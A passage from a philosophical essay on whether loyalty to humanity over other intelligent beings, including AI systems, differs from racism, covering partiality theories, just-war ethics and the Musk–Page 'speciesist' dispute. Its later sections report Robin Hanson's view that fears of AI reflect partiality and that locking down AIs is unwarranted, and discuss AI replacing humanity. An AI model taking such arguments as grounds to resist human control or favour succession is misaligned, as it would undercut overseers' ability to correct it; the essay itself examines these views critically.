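A white supremacist has commitments too, and his race may be the most important of them. McMahan makes a related objection to any theory that derives partiality from what a person happens to care about. If caring more about someone were enough to justify partiality, he says, racists could easily defend themselves. And a mother who feels nothing for her son still owes him special care. A defender of the projects view could reply that only worthwhile projects count. That would exclude the supremacist, but it would also limit how far the view can justify loyalty to humanity. A woman who has spent her life recording dying languages may have a worthwhile commitment to people she will never meet. Most of us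 have no project of this kind, and de Garis's Cosmists have a project that conflicts with such a commitment.

On the relationships view, your relationship with your brother has value in itself, or gives you reasons directly. This view passes the racism test easily, since two strangers of the same race needn't have any relationship. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, David Miller (2005) adds that an attachment creates special duties only if it has intrinsic value and does not rest on injustice. White supremacy meets neither condition, but he thinks nations can meet both.

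The relationships view is hard to extend from brothers to all of humanity. You will never meet most of the eight billion people alive, so you have no more of a relationship with the human in the water than with the newcomers. If one of the newcomers has been your friend for twenty years, the view favours saving her over the human.

Keller rejects both views because he thinks neither captures what it is like to treat a friend or relative well. He defends the individuals view, on which the reason comes from the value of your brother himself. Your brother is worth no more than a stranger, but his value gives you different reasons than it gives people who aren't related to him. This seems true to how a good brother thinks, which is presumably about the man in the water rather than their relationship. It also rules out a common form of racism, the belief that one's own people are worth more. But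 it doesn't explain which connections change the reasons we have. A racist could say that a white stranger's value gives him special reasons, and to answer him we would need to know why brotherhood has this effect and colour doesn't. We would need a similar explanation for species.

One could also try to exclude racism by its effects. John Cottingham, whose view Pugh and colleagues discuss, holds that a partiality is legitimate if it plausibly belongs in most blueprints for human flourishing. He thinks that love of family belongs there and racial partiality doesn't, because the evidence suggests that people do better without it. Pugh and colleagues object, with good reason, that racial discrimination would then be acceptable if the evidence had suggested the opposite. Cottingham also considers "planetism", partiality towards creatures from one's own planet, and seems doubtful that humans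 need it to flourish.

### "Mine", and what we did together

In his 1982 article *Loyalties*, the American philosopher Andrew Oldenquist argued that a loyal person cares about her country or her family as *hers*, and that her loyalty doesn't depend on finding some valuable quality in them. If she cared only about her country's good qualities, she would have the same reason to support any other country that had them.

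Two of Hurka's examples, which Pugh and his co-authors discuss in a companion paper, *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), help to test this idea. In the first, a cloned replica of your wife has every quality you love in your wife. You would have no reason to be partial to the replica, because you have never shared a life with her. Here Oldenquist seems to be right. But in the second example, a former SS soldier and his old comrade served together for years, and each could call the other "mine". Hurka thinks the soldier still has no justification for favouring his comrade, because what they did together was evil.

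So Oldenquist may have described loyalty correctly without showing when it is legitimate. His account suits humanists in one way, since "my species" covers every human, including babies, people in comas and people we have never met. But "my race" also covers all its members, whether or not we have met them. A follower of Oldenquist could say that race loyalty gives people a reason, but that the claims of other people always outweigh it. That would yield the right verdict on the pier, but it would still give some weight to the drowning man's colour, and most people would say it should have none.

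Hurka concludes from his examples that legitimate partiality has two bases, a shared history and the good it has produced. Most compatriots have never met, but together they may have created something as valuable as a national health care system. He thinks this can justify some partiality among them, though less than among people who have produced comparable goods through close contact.

Hurka's account makes partiality depend on what people have done, which gives white supremacists a weak claim. A white nationalist might say that white people built a great civilisation together, but people of other races helped to build it, often under compulsion, and plenty of white people had no part in it. When white people have acted together *because* they were white, it has mostly been to keep others down, and that history resembles the SS soldier's. Black Americans who fought segregation together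 have a much better claim, so the account doesn't rule out every partiality that follows racial lines.

Humanity has to pass the same test. Pugh and colleagues think it does, because science, art and a great deal of human welfare outweigh the evil humans have done. They report this as a common belief, and it may be true. But someone like Singer would also count what humans have done to animals, which makes the balance much less obvious.

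### The pyramid and the table

In an essay published after his death, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a conservative bias, a preference for keeping valuable things that exist even if we could replace them with something more valuable.

- *Particular valuing* is attachment to a valuable thing itself, over and above the amount of value in it. Suppose we could build an even grander Great Pyramid, but only on the same spot, so that we would have to destroy the old one. A person who values the old pyramid in this way may refuse, even if she agrees that the new one would be better.
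- *Personal valuing* is attachment to a thing because of its relation to us. A family may keep a dining table that is barely fit for use because a much-loved relative built it, although it would mean nothing to anyone else.

Cohen thought we value human beings in two ways, and so have two reasons to preserve them. One is that they have a certain form of value, and the other is that "they are us". He said he wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, such as envy, because those features are part of the package that makes us the creatures we cherish.

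Personal valuing has trouble separating loyalty to a species from racism. Cohen imagines a college that teaches only undergraduates. Some new professors want to admit doctoral students, which would improve the undergraduates' education, but an older colleague objects that this would change what the college is. A fellow of an Oxford men's college could have made the same objection to admitting women in the 1960s. To distinguish the two cases, we would have to say that excluding women was unjust and that the wish to preserve an identity doesn't excuse injustice. This is sensible, but the distinction then rests on justice rather than on the attachment.

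Particular valuing does better because it is a response to value that anybody can recognise. Unlike the other arguments for species loyalty, it gives the newcomers a reason to want humanity to continue, just as a visitor to Egypt has a reason to want the pyramid to stay up. But it gives humans an equally good reason to want the newcomers' kind to continue. It also has little bearing on the pier case, since humanity will survive whichever side you swim to.

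Cohen concedes that a large enough gain in value can outweigh the bias. It may then be right to make the replacement, although it would be fitting to mourn what we had lost. His theory might therefore imply that we should let sufficiently better newcomers take our place. Pugh and colleagues also suspect that his conservatism may be no more than status quo bias, the habit of preferring whatever we already have.

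### A history only humans share

Pugh and colleagues want a partiality for humanity that doesn't depend on Cohen's theory of value. They begin with a fire. A permanently unconscious human is in one room, a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person is in another, and you can save only one. They think you have to save the alien. When Williams's rescuers hurry to the burning building, on this view, they are assuming that the humans inside are persons. (The surveys about humans and chimpanzees suggest that many people would be less sure about the alien.)

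In a second fire, the human and the nonhuman are both persons. Pugh and colleagues think it is permissible to save the human. The two don't differ in any capacity that makes someone a person, so your reason for choosing the human must come from her relation to you.

They propose that this relation is a shared history. Over a long biological and cultural past, humans developed the capacities that make them persons, and did so only with other humans. Chimpanzees share an earlier part of our past, and dogs have taken part in our culture, but neither shared the part in which we developed those capacities. The companion paper adds that a person's life has more meaning if she belongs to a joint human enterprise, so she would lose something if other humans disappeared, including those she has never met.

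Humanity's development of reason and language provides a better answer to the racist than any appeal to resemblance. No race developed either on its own, so nobody can make the same argument for loyalty to white people.

However, the partiality it supports is weak. Pugh and colleagues suggest that our duties to persons, human or not, come first, and that partiality for humanity may only break ties. McMahan doubts that belonging to a species has this kind of value. Even if it does, he says, it could justify doing only "marginally more" for our own. On the pier, then, you could have saved your brother instead of the two newcomers, but you should save them rather than a stranger whose only tie to you is that she is human.

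The companion paper also makes the bolder claim that humans may save humanity rather than an alien civilisation that is objectively more valuable, "at least up to a point". This is hard to reconcile with a tie-breaker, since the two civilisations are not equally valuable. It makes more sense if the reason to favour humans is much stronger for the whole group than for any one member. The human enterprise would continue after the death of a single stranger, who is one of billions taking part in it, but it would end if humanity did.

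Pugh and colleagues developed their account for a debate about human enhancement, where they think it justifies only limited objections. It can give us reason to refuse to be replaced by superior "post-humans", but not to refuse drugs that lengthen life, since these would help people keep capacities they already value. If moral enhancement were the only way to stop a few people from destroying everyone else, the duty to protect persons would override partiality. They admit that their account is a sketch and may turn out to be speciesism under another name.

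### Who belongs to the history?

Humans developed their capacities only with each other because there was nobody else to do it with. If the newcomers had been here for two centuries, working beside humans in hospitals and laboratories and singing in the same choirs, they would share much of our past, and anyone who bases loyalty on a shared past would have to be loyal to them too. If the economist Robin Hanson is right that AIs are our descendants, they may also have a place in that shared past.

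Some humans share less of this history. A newborn baby hasn't done anything with anyone. Saying that the human past is hers because she is human would make the argument circular, and an essay in The New York Review of Books shows the same problem with nations. The French historian Ernest Renan held that a shared past helps to make a nation. But no living American took part in the founding of the United States, and the ancestors of many were elsewhere at the time. If the founding is their past only because they are American, it can't also be what makes them American. Likewise, shared history can't explain why being human matters if the baby has to be human before the history is hers.

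Perhaps a person inherits humanity's past by descent. That would include every human, but racists also appeal to descent and could make the same argument for a narrower line of ancestors. Or perhaps she acquires that past by learning its story from others as she grows up, which is closer to what Renan meant. A newcomer's child adopted by humans could acquire it that way too.

McMahan's account of what compatriots owe each other avoids this circle by relying on fairness and gratitude. People who benefit from cooperation should do their share. A nation has also given its members the language they think in and much of what makes their lives decent, so they owe it gratitude even if it is no better than its neighbours. We can extend this argument to humanity, which has given most of us farming, mathematics and vaccines. It doesn't support racial loyalty, because people don't owe gratitude to a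 skin colour. But McMahan says that members owe their debt to the nation as a whole, and only indirectly to each other. A debt to humanity would likewise give you reason to preserve what humans have achieved and pass it on, but little reason to choose the human in the water. A newcomer whom human doctors had cured would also owe this debt.

In *Eigenism*, Dan Hendrycks (2026) replaces group membership with degrees of connectedness. He proposes that an agent judge outcomes by the sum $\sum c \cdot w$, where *w* is a being's wellbeing and *c* is its connectedness to the agent. Connectedness is the fraction of the agent's own pattern, such as her memories, values and relationships, that the other being carries. Hendrycks applies this to machines as well as people, so an AI that has shared years of someone's life matters more to her than one that hasn't.

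In a simplified version of the formula, everyone who carries a piece of the pattern gets an equal share of the credit for it. Your brother gets a large share for memories that only the two of you have. If you share a trait with a billion people, each of them gets a billionth, so neither race nor species would justify saving the one on the right. But the shares of the whole group add up to the full credit, so on this theory the end of humanity could matter a good deal to you even if the death of one stranger hardly did. The end of a race could also matter a good deal to anyone whose sense of who he is depends on that race.

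Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, argues that some relationships justify partiality only in certain contexts or for certain goods. A trade unionist may stand by her fellow members in a strike, for example, but her loyalty does not justify saving them from drowning before other people. Loyalty to humanity may likewise be a reason to keep humanity going without being a reason to rescue humans first.

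A test for racism may need to cover hopes for a group's survival as well as choices about whom to rescue. A woman who hopes that people will still speak Welsh in three hundred years isn't a racist, because she values something people have made and handed on. A man who hopes that there will still be white people, and doesn't care what they speak or how they live, probably is, since what he values is a bloodline. A humanist can be like the woman and hope that human music and jokes will last, but a rival intelligence could learn the music and perhaps the jokes too. If the humanist insists that the musicians must also be human, she needs a reason that applies to all humans and nobody else. She could appeal to shared descent, or to the bare fact that humans are her own group, but a racist could use either reason just as well.

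## Does a reason to favour one's own group become a reason to fight?

Suppose your brother is the one on the right of the pier, so you may swim to him and leave the two strangers. When you reach him, you find that he will drown without a lifebelt, and the only one nearby is keeping another swimmer afloat. Nearly everyone says you may not pull it off her. Your brother matters to you as much as he did a moment ago, but saving him would now mean taking away what keeps someone else alive, whereas before you were only deciding where to spend your own effort.

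The woman in the lifebelt only wants you to leave her alone, and she would have been safe if you had stayed at home. Philosophers call a duty to help people a positive duty and a duty not to harm them a negative one. Most people who write about loyalty think it can outweigh positive duties to strangers, but not serious negative ones. Seth Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, calls this view the orthodoxy and rejects it.

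So a humanist who wants to fight the newcomers has to explain either why the newcomers have lost their protection against harm or what outweighs that protection.

### The man with the knife

A man breaks into Nora's flat and comes at her with a knife, and she shoots him. She may do this because he is liable, meaning he has lost his right not to be attacked, usually by being responsible for an unjust threat. The postman on the stairs is not liable, so she may not shoot him, even if the noise would scare the intruder off.

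Her defence must also be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would do. If she can safely lock herself in the bathroom until the police come, she shouldn't shoot. And it must be proportionate, meaning that the harm isn't excessive for the good it protects. She may not kill a man to stop him taking her umbrella. If the bullet might go through the wall into a neighbour's bedroom, she must also consider the risk to the neighbour.

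Now suppose that the man is attacking Nora's sister, and Nora arrives with the gun. She may shoot him, but so may a plumber who has never met either sister, or a newcomer who is visiting. Being a sister affects how much danger Nora should accept. She might have to step in front of the knife, while the plumber could decently run for help. Lazar distinguishes a duty's *stringency*, which is how much it can require its holder to sacrifice, from its *gravity*, which is its weight against other moral claims. Love clearly makes Nora's duty more stringent, but her permission to shoot doesn't depend on love.

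### An unjust attacker

If the newcomers arrive in warships and start killing people for their land, humans may fight back for the same reason as Nora. Loyalty might keep them fighting. Lazar cites a survey of 568 American infantrymen who had fought in Sicily and North Africa. They said that wanting to finish the job, solidarity with their group and thoughts of home kept them going, and they hardly mentioned idealism. But a soldier may shoot an unjust attacker because the attacker is liable, whatever keeps the soldier fighting. Jeff McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, a reply to Lazar, calls an appeal to loyalty "otiose" in such cases.

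John Locke wrote in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that we may kill a man who makes war on us for the same reason that we may kill a wolf or a lion. Locke argued that such a man has abandoned the law of reason and lives by force, so others may treat him as a beast of prey. Locke likens the man to a wolf because of his conduct, so the comparison would also apply to a human who attacked peaceful newcomers.

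Comparing an aggressor to a wolf can mislead, because few people ask whether the rest of the wolf's pack had anything to do with the attack. A person isn't liable for an attack just because other members of their group carried it out. Locke himself gave the victor in a just war no power over people who had taken no part in the injustice.

In a real war it's hard to say who is liable to be killed. The invading force will include cooks, and conscripts who fire into the air. Lazar argues that if a small contribution is enough, then most adults in a modern state are liable, since they vote and pay taxes. If liability takes serious responsibility, many of the soldiers whom the defenders must kill to win are not liable. He accepts the more demanding standard and concludes that any likely war violates some people's rights. We should therefore be pacifists unless something can override those rights,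 and he thinks loyalty is one of the things that can.

McMahan agrees that some soldiers on the unjust side aren't liable to be killed, though he thinks there are fewer of them. He offers other justifications for killing them. By fighting, they give their opponents good reason to believe that they are liable. Most of them are also liable to *some* harm, so only the rest of the harm needs further justification, and inflicting it may be a lesser evil than letting the unjust side win. These arguments don't depend on which group anyone belongs to, so a newcomer who fought to protect humans could use them too.

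### A rival who has done nothing wrong

The newcomers in our original story crowd humans out without attacking anybody, but they may still be partly to blame. If they could limit their growth without much hardship and refuse to, they are taking more than their fair share of the land and water. Humans could then fence off land or refuse to sell it. McMahan's idea that people can be liable to lesser harms but not to death seems right here. But if the newcomers' biology gives them no way to have fewer children, and they take no more land per head than we do, none of them has done anything to lose the right not to be attacked. Killing them for their land would be like pulling the swimmer out of her lifebelt.

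One could reply that creatures whose interests conflict so deeply with ours have no rights against us. Elizabeth Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, says something like this about rats and mice that live in human homes. In her view, a creature's rights depend partly on the relations it can have with those who would have to respect them. These animals cannot adjust their behaviour to our interests, and we cannot negotiate with them. She calls this a "permanent state of war", in which respecting their interests unilaterally would amount to surrender. She thinks we may kill them and drive them out, but not torture them for fun.

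Locke's aggressor is at fault, since he could have kept the peace. Anderson's argument about rats doesn't require the rival to be at fault, but it does require both that the rival's interests are essentially opposed to ours and that the rival is incapable of compromise. The newcomers keep their promises and settle quarrels peacefully, so at most the first condition is true of them. Anderson also counts living in separate habitats as a kind of peace.

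Anderson's argument would apply to an intelligent rival only if the rival could not make or keep any agreement. People have often believed this of human enemies, and called them vermin. Anderson rejects that comparison because hostility between human groups comes from identities that people can give up. Anyone who compares a rival intelligence to vermin should at least have tried to negotiate with it first.

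Alasdair MacIntyre's *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984) describes a similar conflict between nations. Two communities may each need exclusive use of the same land or fuel to survive as distinct communities. An impersonal morality would divide the resource so that each individual counts equally. A patriot must pursue her own community's interests and be willing to go to war if its survival is at stake. MacIntyre reports the critics' view that a patriotism which always gave way to impersonal morality would be emasculated.

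He sets out a case for the patriot without claiming that she is right. It rests on the premises that people learn morality only in the version their own community teaches, that goods found in the community's shared life justify its moral rules, and that people need their neighbours' support to keep behaving well. If this is true, someone cut off from her community may lose her hold on morality altogether, so loyalty to the community cannot simply be opposed to morality.

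MacIntyre leaves open whether patriotism is a virtue. He concedes that it is "a permanent source of moral danger", because the patriot puts her nation's central project beyond criticism. He gives the example of Adam von Trott, who stayed in Germany to help overthrow Hitler from within because he didn't want the country itself destroyed. To do so he had to appear loyal to the regime, which unavoidably strengthened it. MacIntyre thinks impersonal morality is dangerous too, since a country needs soldiers who won't make their service depend on an impartial judgment of each war.

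This argument explains why losing one's community could be a moral disaster, but not why the newcomers, who also learned their morality in a community, should die to prevent it. It is also weaker when extinction is slow, because almost everyone would still grow up and live among other humans, and the people who would have been born later won't exist to be deprived of anything.

### Lazar's meteors

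Lazar goes further than MacIntyre and argues directly that loyalty can outweigh the rights of someone who has done nothing wrong. He asks us to compare three choices that a woman with a missile launcher might face:

- A meteor will kill five strangers. She can deflect it, but it will then kill one other stranger.
- One meteor is heading for five strangers and another for her daughter. She can deflect only one of them, and it will land harmlessly in a field.
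- A single meteor is heading for her daughter. She can deflect it, but it will then kill a stranger.

Lazar thinks the mother ought to save the five even though the one dies, and ought to save her daughter rather than the five. If her daughter outweighs the five and the five outweigh the one, then her daughter outweighs the one. So she should deflect the third meteor and kill the stranger.

He illustrates the argument's structure with numbers that he says are arbitrary. The reasons against killing the stranger total 1,000, with 100 for the stranger's interests and 900 for the wrong of killing. The reasons to save the five total 1,050, or 210 each. The reasons for a mother to save her daughter total 1,100.

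An example that Lazar adapts from Frances Kamm shows that permissions don't always form a chain like this. You may break an appointment to rescue a drowning child at great risk to yourself. You may also decline the risk and practise your golf instead. But you may not break the appointment to practise your golf. Lazar answers that the danger, not the golf, excused you from the rescue. The mother has her daughter's life at stake in both of her choices.

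Lazar takes another version of the objection more seriously. Perhaps the mother may leave the five to die only because morality can't demand that she sacrifice her daughter. That would excuse her from helping them, but it wouldn't entitle her to kill anybody. His preferred version of the argument avoids this problem because its premise is that she *must* save her daughter rather than the five. He believes this but admits that he has no conclusive argument for it, and many people would surely say only that she may save her daughter.

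McMahan objects that even if the argument works for meteors, the example is too unlike war. The mother redirects a threat that already exists, whereas soldiers almost always create a new one. He recalls Philippa Foot's example of doctors who can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill another. Releasing the gas seems wrong, although turning a runaway trolley from five people towards one seems permissible. McMahan also doubts that any but the closest relationships could justify killing a bystander. Nobody may do it for a neighbour, even if a parent might be allowed to do it for a child. And a soldier hardly ever knows that killing a particular enemy will save his child, since at most it slightly reduces the danger.

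Lazar replies in *A Reply to McMahan* that some killings of people who aren't liable are worse than others. It is especially bad to use someone opportunistically, as a father would if he killed a stranger for her organs. By contrast, he calls a killing *eliminative* if the killer gains nothing he wouldn't have had if the victim had never been there. Lazar also thinks it less wrong to kill soldiers, who are armed and often chose to take the risk, than to kill civilians. He concludes that loyalty can justify killing some soldiers who aren't liable, but not deliberately killing civilians. (Michael Walzer would allow even that in a supreme emergency.) Lazar applies his conclusion to soldiers on both sides, including those fighting for a just cause.

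McMahan thinks no plausible argument could justify killing soldiers on the just side. If a just soldier is about to shoot an unjust one, the unjust soldier is liable to be killed, and his comrade's affection for him doesn't change that. Their friendship has the same defect as that of the SS comrades in Hurka's example, since it grew out of an unjust war. The comrade would also be killing the just soldier intentionally and preventing him from achieving a just aim, which makes this case different from one in which a stray meteor might hit a bystander.

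McMahan seems right that Lazar has not shown that shooting a soldier who isn't liable to be killed is no worse than deflecting a meteor onto a stranger. That doesn't follow from the plausible claim that some killings are more wrong than others.

The argument gives even less support to killing the blameless newcomers. Killing them for their land would be eliminative, since we would have had the land if they had never come. But most of them are unarmed parents and children, who resemble Lazar's civilians. The killing would also save descendants three centuries away, and the duties Lazar describes come from shared lives, which nobody alive has with those descendants. He sets aside duties to compatriots as such.

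If children were already starving because of the crowding, Lazar's argument might give their parents some justification for fighting. But the parents would be fighting for their children, and the same justification would apply against other humans. Only loyalty to humanity as such could justify killing for the sake of distant descendants, and that loyalty seems too weak if, as Pugh and colleagues suggest, our duties to non-human persons come first.

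### A benevolent reformer

Williams's managerial visitors want to rid us of our prejudices and many of our customs without hurting anyone. MacIntyre gives historical examples of a similar conflict. Scottish Gaels, Iroquois and Bedouin regarded raiding their traditional enemies as essential to a good life. The settled communities they raided thought they had a responsibility to subdue the raiders and re-educate them for peaceful work. MacIntyre thinks patriotism and impersonal morality cannot be reconciled here either.

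But the farmers the raiders robbed could also appeal to self-defence. If newcomers kept dying in human quarrels, the reformers might have a case that *we* are liable, at least to whatever restraint would stop the killing.

Suppose instead that humans threaten nobody, and the reformers mean to alter us whether or not we agree. Locke held that anyone who tries to get another person into his absolute power puts himself in a state of war with that person. So if a kindly surgeon comes to remove Nora's bad temper while she sleeps, she may resist him, and her justification doesn't depend on loyalty to hot-tempered people or to humans. How much force she may use depends on what she would lose. Destroying her memories and attachments would be close to killing her. If the operation only took away her taste for gossip, shooting the surgeon would be excessive, and she should in any case try to escape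 first.

In another version of the case, the reformers ask first, and most parents gladly use their schools and clinics. The reformers have threatened nobody, so they keep their right not to be attacked. Loyalty would be the only justification left for violence, and it would have to justify killing a teacher for what willing pupils learned from her.

Lazar says that even his argument cannot justify war against an enemy who threatens only political and social goods, such as institutions or the stable culture that people need for a good life. Loyalty could still give people reason to run their own schools, refuse the treatments, and try to persuade their neighbours to do the same.

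### A rival with a better claim

Suppose that 100 humans and 150 newcomers live in two settlements in a dry valley. The only spring can supply one settlement, and everyone in the other will die. Neither group got there first or has wronged the other. If the humans fight and win, they will save 100 of ours and kill 150 of theirs. If the newcomers fight and win, they will save 150 and kill 100. (This is an illustration with invented numbers, and it leaves out the chance of defeat.)

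| How each side counts | May the humans fight? | May the newcomers fight? |
|---|---|---|
| Every life counts once | 100 against 150: no | 150 against 100: yes |
| Own lives count double | 200 against 150: yes | 300 against 100: yes |
| Own lives count double, and killing is twice as bad as failing to save | 200 against 300: no | 300 against 200: yes |
| Own lives count double, and killing is five times as bad as failing to save | 200 against 750: no | 300 against 500: no |

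If every life counts equally, only the newcomers are justified in fighting. Humans who attacked them anyway would be like the man with the knife, and the newcomers could shoot them in self-defence. But if each side counts its own lives double, both are justified in fighting.

Any weight above 1.5, the ratio of the larger group to the smaller, is enough for the humans, so they don't need to go as far as double. The closer the two groups are in size, the less loyalty it takes to justify both in fighting. If there were 100 on each side, the slightest preference for one's own, even one meant only to break ties, would permit each settlement to wipe out the other.

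This can't be right, and it happens because the first two rows treat killing someone as no worse than failing to save her. If we call the weight of one's own lives *w* and the extra badness of killing *k*, the humans may fight only if

$$100w > 150k.$$

In Lazar's meteor example, the reasons against killing a stranger come to 1,000 and the reasons to save one come to 210, so *k* is about 4.8. To justify the attack, the humans would have to give their own lives more than seven times the usual weight. Even the reasons to save the daughter come to only 1,100, about five times the reasons to save a stranger. So on these numbers a human could not justify the attack even if all 100 people in the settlement were her children, though a newcomer with 150 children in the other settlement could.

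Lazar's numbers show why a person can strongly favour her own people in a rescue and still not be permitted to kill for them. The numbers are only a model, and nobody should use them to decide whether to go to war.

The sums also leave out group survival. If these were the last humans and the newcomers had other settlements, the end of humanity would be a further loss. An impartial observer who valued the continued existence of groups might then side with the humans, even though there were fewer of them. If both settlements were the last of their kind, she would have to count a similar loss on each side, and the newcomers might again have the better claim.

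### Can both sides be justified?

When each settlement counts its own lives double and ignores the difference between killing and failing to save, each is justified in destroying the other. This may seem to prove that the reasoning is wrong, because we expect a justification for killing to determine which side should back down. Liability does this in Nora's flat, where she may shoot the intruder but he may not then stab her in self-defence.

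But agent-relative reasons can conflict without anybody making a mistake, as when two fathers run for the last place in a lifeboat, each for his own son. Neither has to think the other is wrong to run. Similarly, "the humans may fight" and "the newcomers may fight" don't contradict each other. Lazar accepts that soldiers on both sides of a war can sometimes fight justifiably.

But the fathers are only racing. Neither has a right to win, so the winner doesn't wrong the loser by running faster. If one father threw the other's son out of the boat, he would violate a right the boy already had. It's much harder to accept that each father may do this to the other's son.

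Lazar has a consistent answer, because he thinks a duty keeps its force even when a weightier one overrides it. Killing someone who isn't liable to be killed still wrongs her, even if the killing is justified. Both settlements could then be justified in fighting, though each would wrong the other. Most people who say that humanity has a right to defend itself want more than this. The humans couldn't claim that the newcomers have no complaint, or expect them to give up the spring. Nor could they expect help from a traveller with no loyalty to either settlement, who would probably favour the larger one.

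So the symmetry isn't a logical defect, but it means the justification can guide only people who already belong to one side, and it may not guide even them very well. Derek Parfit pointed out that when people all pursue their own agent-relative aims, they can all achieve those aims less well.

Suppose the settlements could lay a second pipe and share the water, which would save 60 humans and 90 newcomers. If they fight instead, each has an even chance of winning, and the losers all die. If the humans count each human life double, sharing is worth 210 to them. War is worth 200 if they win and 150 if they lose, or 175 on average. If the newcomers count their own lives double, sharing is worth 240 to them and war 200 on average. So both sides should prefer sharing, even if they remain just as partial. Fighting also fails the test of necessity when a less harmful way to save people is available.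 The same would be true of a bargain between humans and AI systems, if both could rely on it.

That is a serious condition. If each settlement knows that the other feels entitled to attack, each has a reason to attack first, and they may never lay the pipe. A public rule against such attacks would make both safer. Lazar describes a similar defence of the ban on targeting civilians, which holds that enemies would agree to the ban because it best protects their own people. Loyal humans and loyal newcomers could both accept such a rule before they knew who would be stronger. The humans have more reason than most to want one, since the newcomers in our story are stronger.

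## Is siding with humans against artificial minds loyalty or bias?

Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page have already had the quarrel between Williams's resisters and collaborators, over machines that might one day replace us. They argued about artificial intelligence at Musk's forty-fourth birthday party in 2015, and Page called Musk a "specieist". IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, which relies on a New York Times report, adds that the argument reportedly ended their friendship. According to the Times, Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity.

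Musk told the story again under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*). Musk called this insane, and Page called him a speciesist. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a milder part of the testimony, in which Page predicted utopia and Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously.

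Musk's memory of an old argument is weak evidence of what Page believes. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", and Musk had a reason to tell it in court because it made founding OpenAI look like an attempt to save mankind. But Musk isn't the only source for Page's general outlook. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal essay that cites the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page argues that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds.

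If Musk remembers correctly, the insult doesn't fit what he had just said. He objected to AI killing every human, and nobody needs a special loyalty to humans to condemn that. Someone who would equally condemn humans for wiping out a population of conscious machines isn't a speciesist. The charge is stronger against a person who would still want humans to prevail if nobody died and the machines had lives as good as ours. Musk may be such a person, because he testified that Page insulted him for caring about humans more than AI.

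Musk's later remarks are harder to interpret. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes a tweet from August 2014 in which he hoped that we were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its operating system. In a post reported in early October 2026, Musk called "Propagating super intelligence to the stars" a "great success condition for a biological bootloader".

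Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) took this to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples it. The magazine asked Musk's company xAI whether its policy was successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good or at least acceptable, and got no immediate answer. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk had recast his old warning but kept his concerns about safety. Earlier in the year, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) had concluded that Musk didn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

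In another interview in December, Musk said he wants a future in which humanity and AI both develop (Gândul, *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*, 2026). He also repeated that Page accused him of speciesism for wanting to preserve humanity (Vedomosti, *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция*, 2026).

In the October post, Musk doesn't mention humanity by name or say what should become of it. A real bootloader stays on the machine after the operating system starts, and humans could likewise send machine minds to the stars and go on living at home. Still, Musk judges our success in the post by what we set in motion, and in 2014 he hoped there was more to us than that. His tone has clearly changed, but the post doesn't show that he has become a successionist.

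### Hanson's us and them

Robin Hanson thinks something like Page's charge is true of many people who fear AI. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he describes recording conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people and looking for the factor that best explained their disagreements. He settled on partiality, or how strongly people feel that humans are "us" and AIs are "them". He thinks hardly any other division makes people so partial.

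Hanson's evidence is that certain beliefs tend to go together. People who feel most partial to humans expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting with each other. They put a lower value on AI experiences, and many worry that AIs won't have any. They think human nature has a core that will keep our descendants recognisable. They also credit the peace we enjoy to human goodwill, whereas Hanson credits law and competition. He thinks this combination would be puzzling unless partiality was driving the beliefs. People who favour their own race or nation also tend to think badly of outsiders and to believe that insiders share some essence.

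Hanson then asks why we should fear AIs more than our own distant descendants. Human values have changed enormously, and he thinks reason influenced those changes only modestly. He expects them to speed up even without AI. Each generation takes over positions of power from the one before, and a future generation might even hide its intentions and then take property and lives in a violent revolution. We accept these risks from humans, yet the people most worried about AI want to lock AIs down and, as he puts it, brainwash them to love us.

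He thinks the fear has an evolutionary origin. People evolved to favour particular factions when this helped them leave descendants, and he thinks we have over-generalised this into a rule of favouring our own side more strongly the more different the other side feels. AIs feel about as different as anything could. He adds that being on the autistic spectrum may make him more tolerant of strange minds than most people are, though this doesn't make him wrong. He would accept some cheap precautions, such as making developers liable for damage from an AI that suddenly grows in power, or insurance against robots taking most jobs.

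The correlation between beliefs is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because a single factual belief could produce much of it. Someone who thinks that training can make a system useful without giving it human values will naturally expect AIs to differ from us more than our grandchildren do, and to deceive us when it benefits them. Hanson grants that seeing differences can cause partiality, and vice versa.

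He also quotes a forecasting study that fits his theory badly. The median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that left fewer than 5,000 humans alive. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. Greater fondness for humans is unlikely to explain why the experts' estimate was ten times as high. A likelier reason, suggested in the article he quotes, is that people who already think AI is important choose to work on it.

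Even a fear that comes from partiality may be correct. A man may distrust his new neighbour only because of her accent, and she may still be planning to burgle him. Realising that his suspicion came from her accent gives him a reason to look at the evidence again, but it doesn't show whether she is dangerous.

### Are AIs our descendants?

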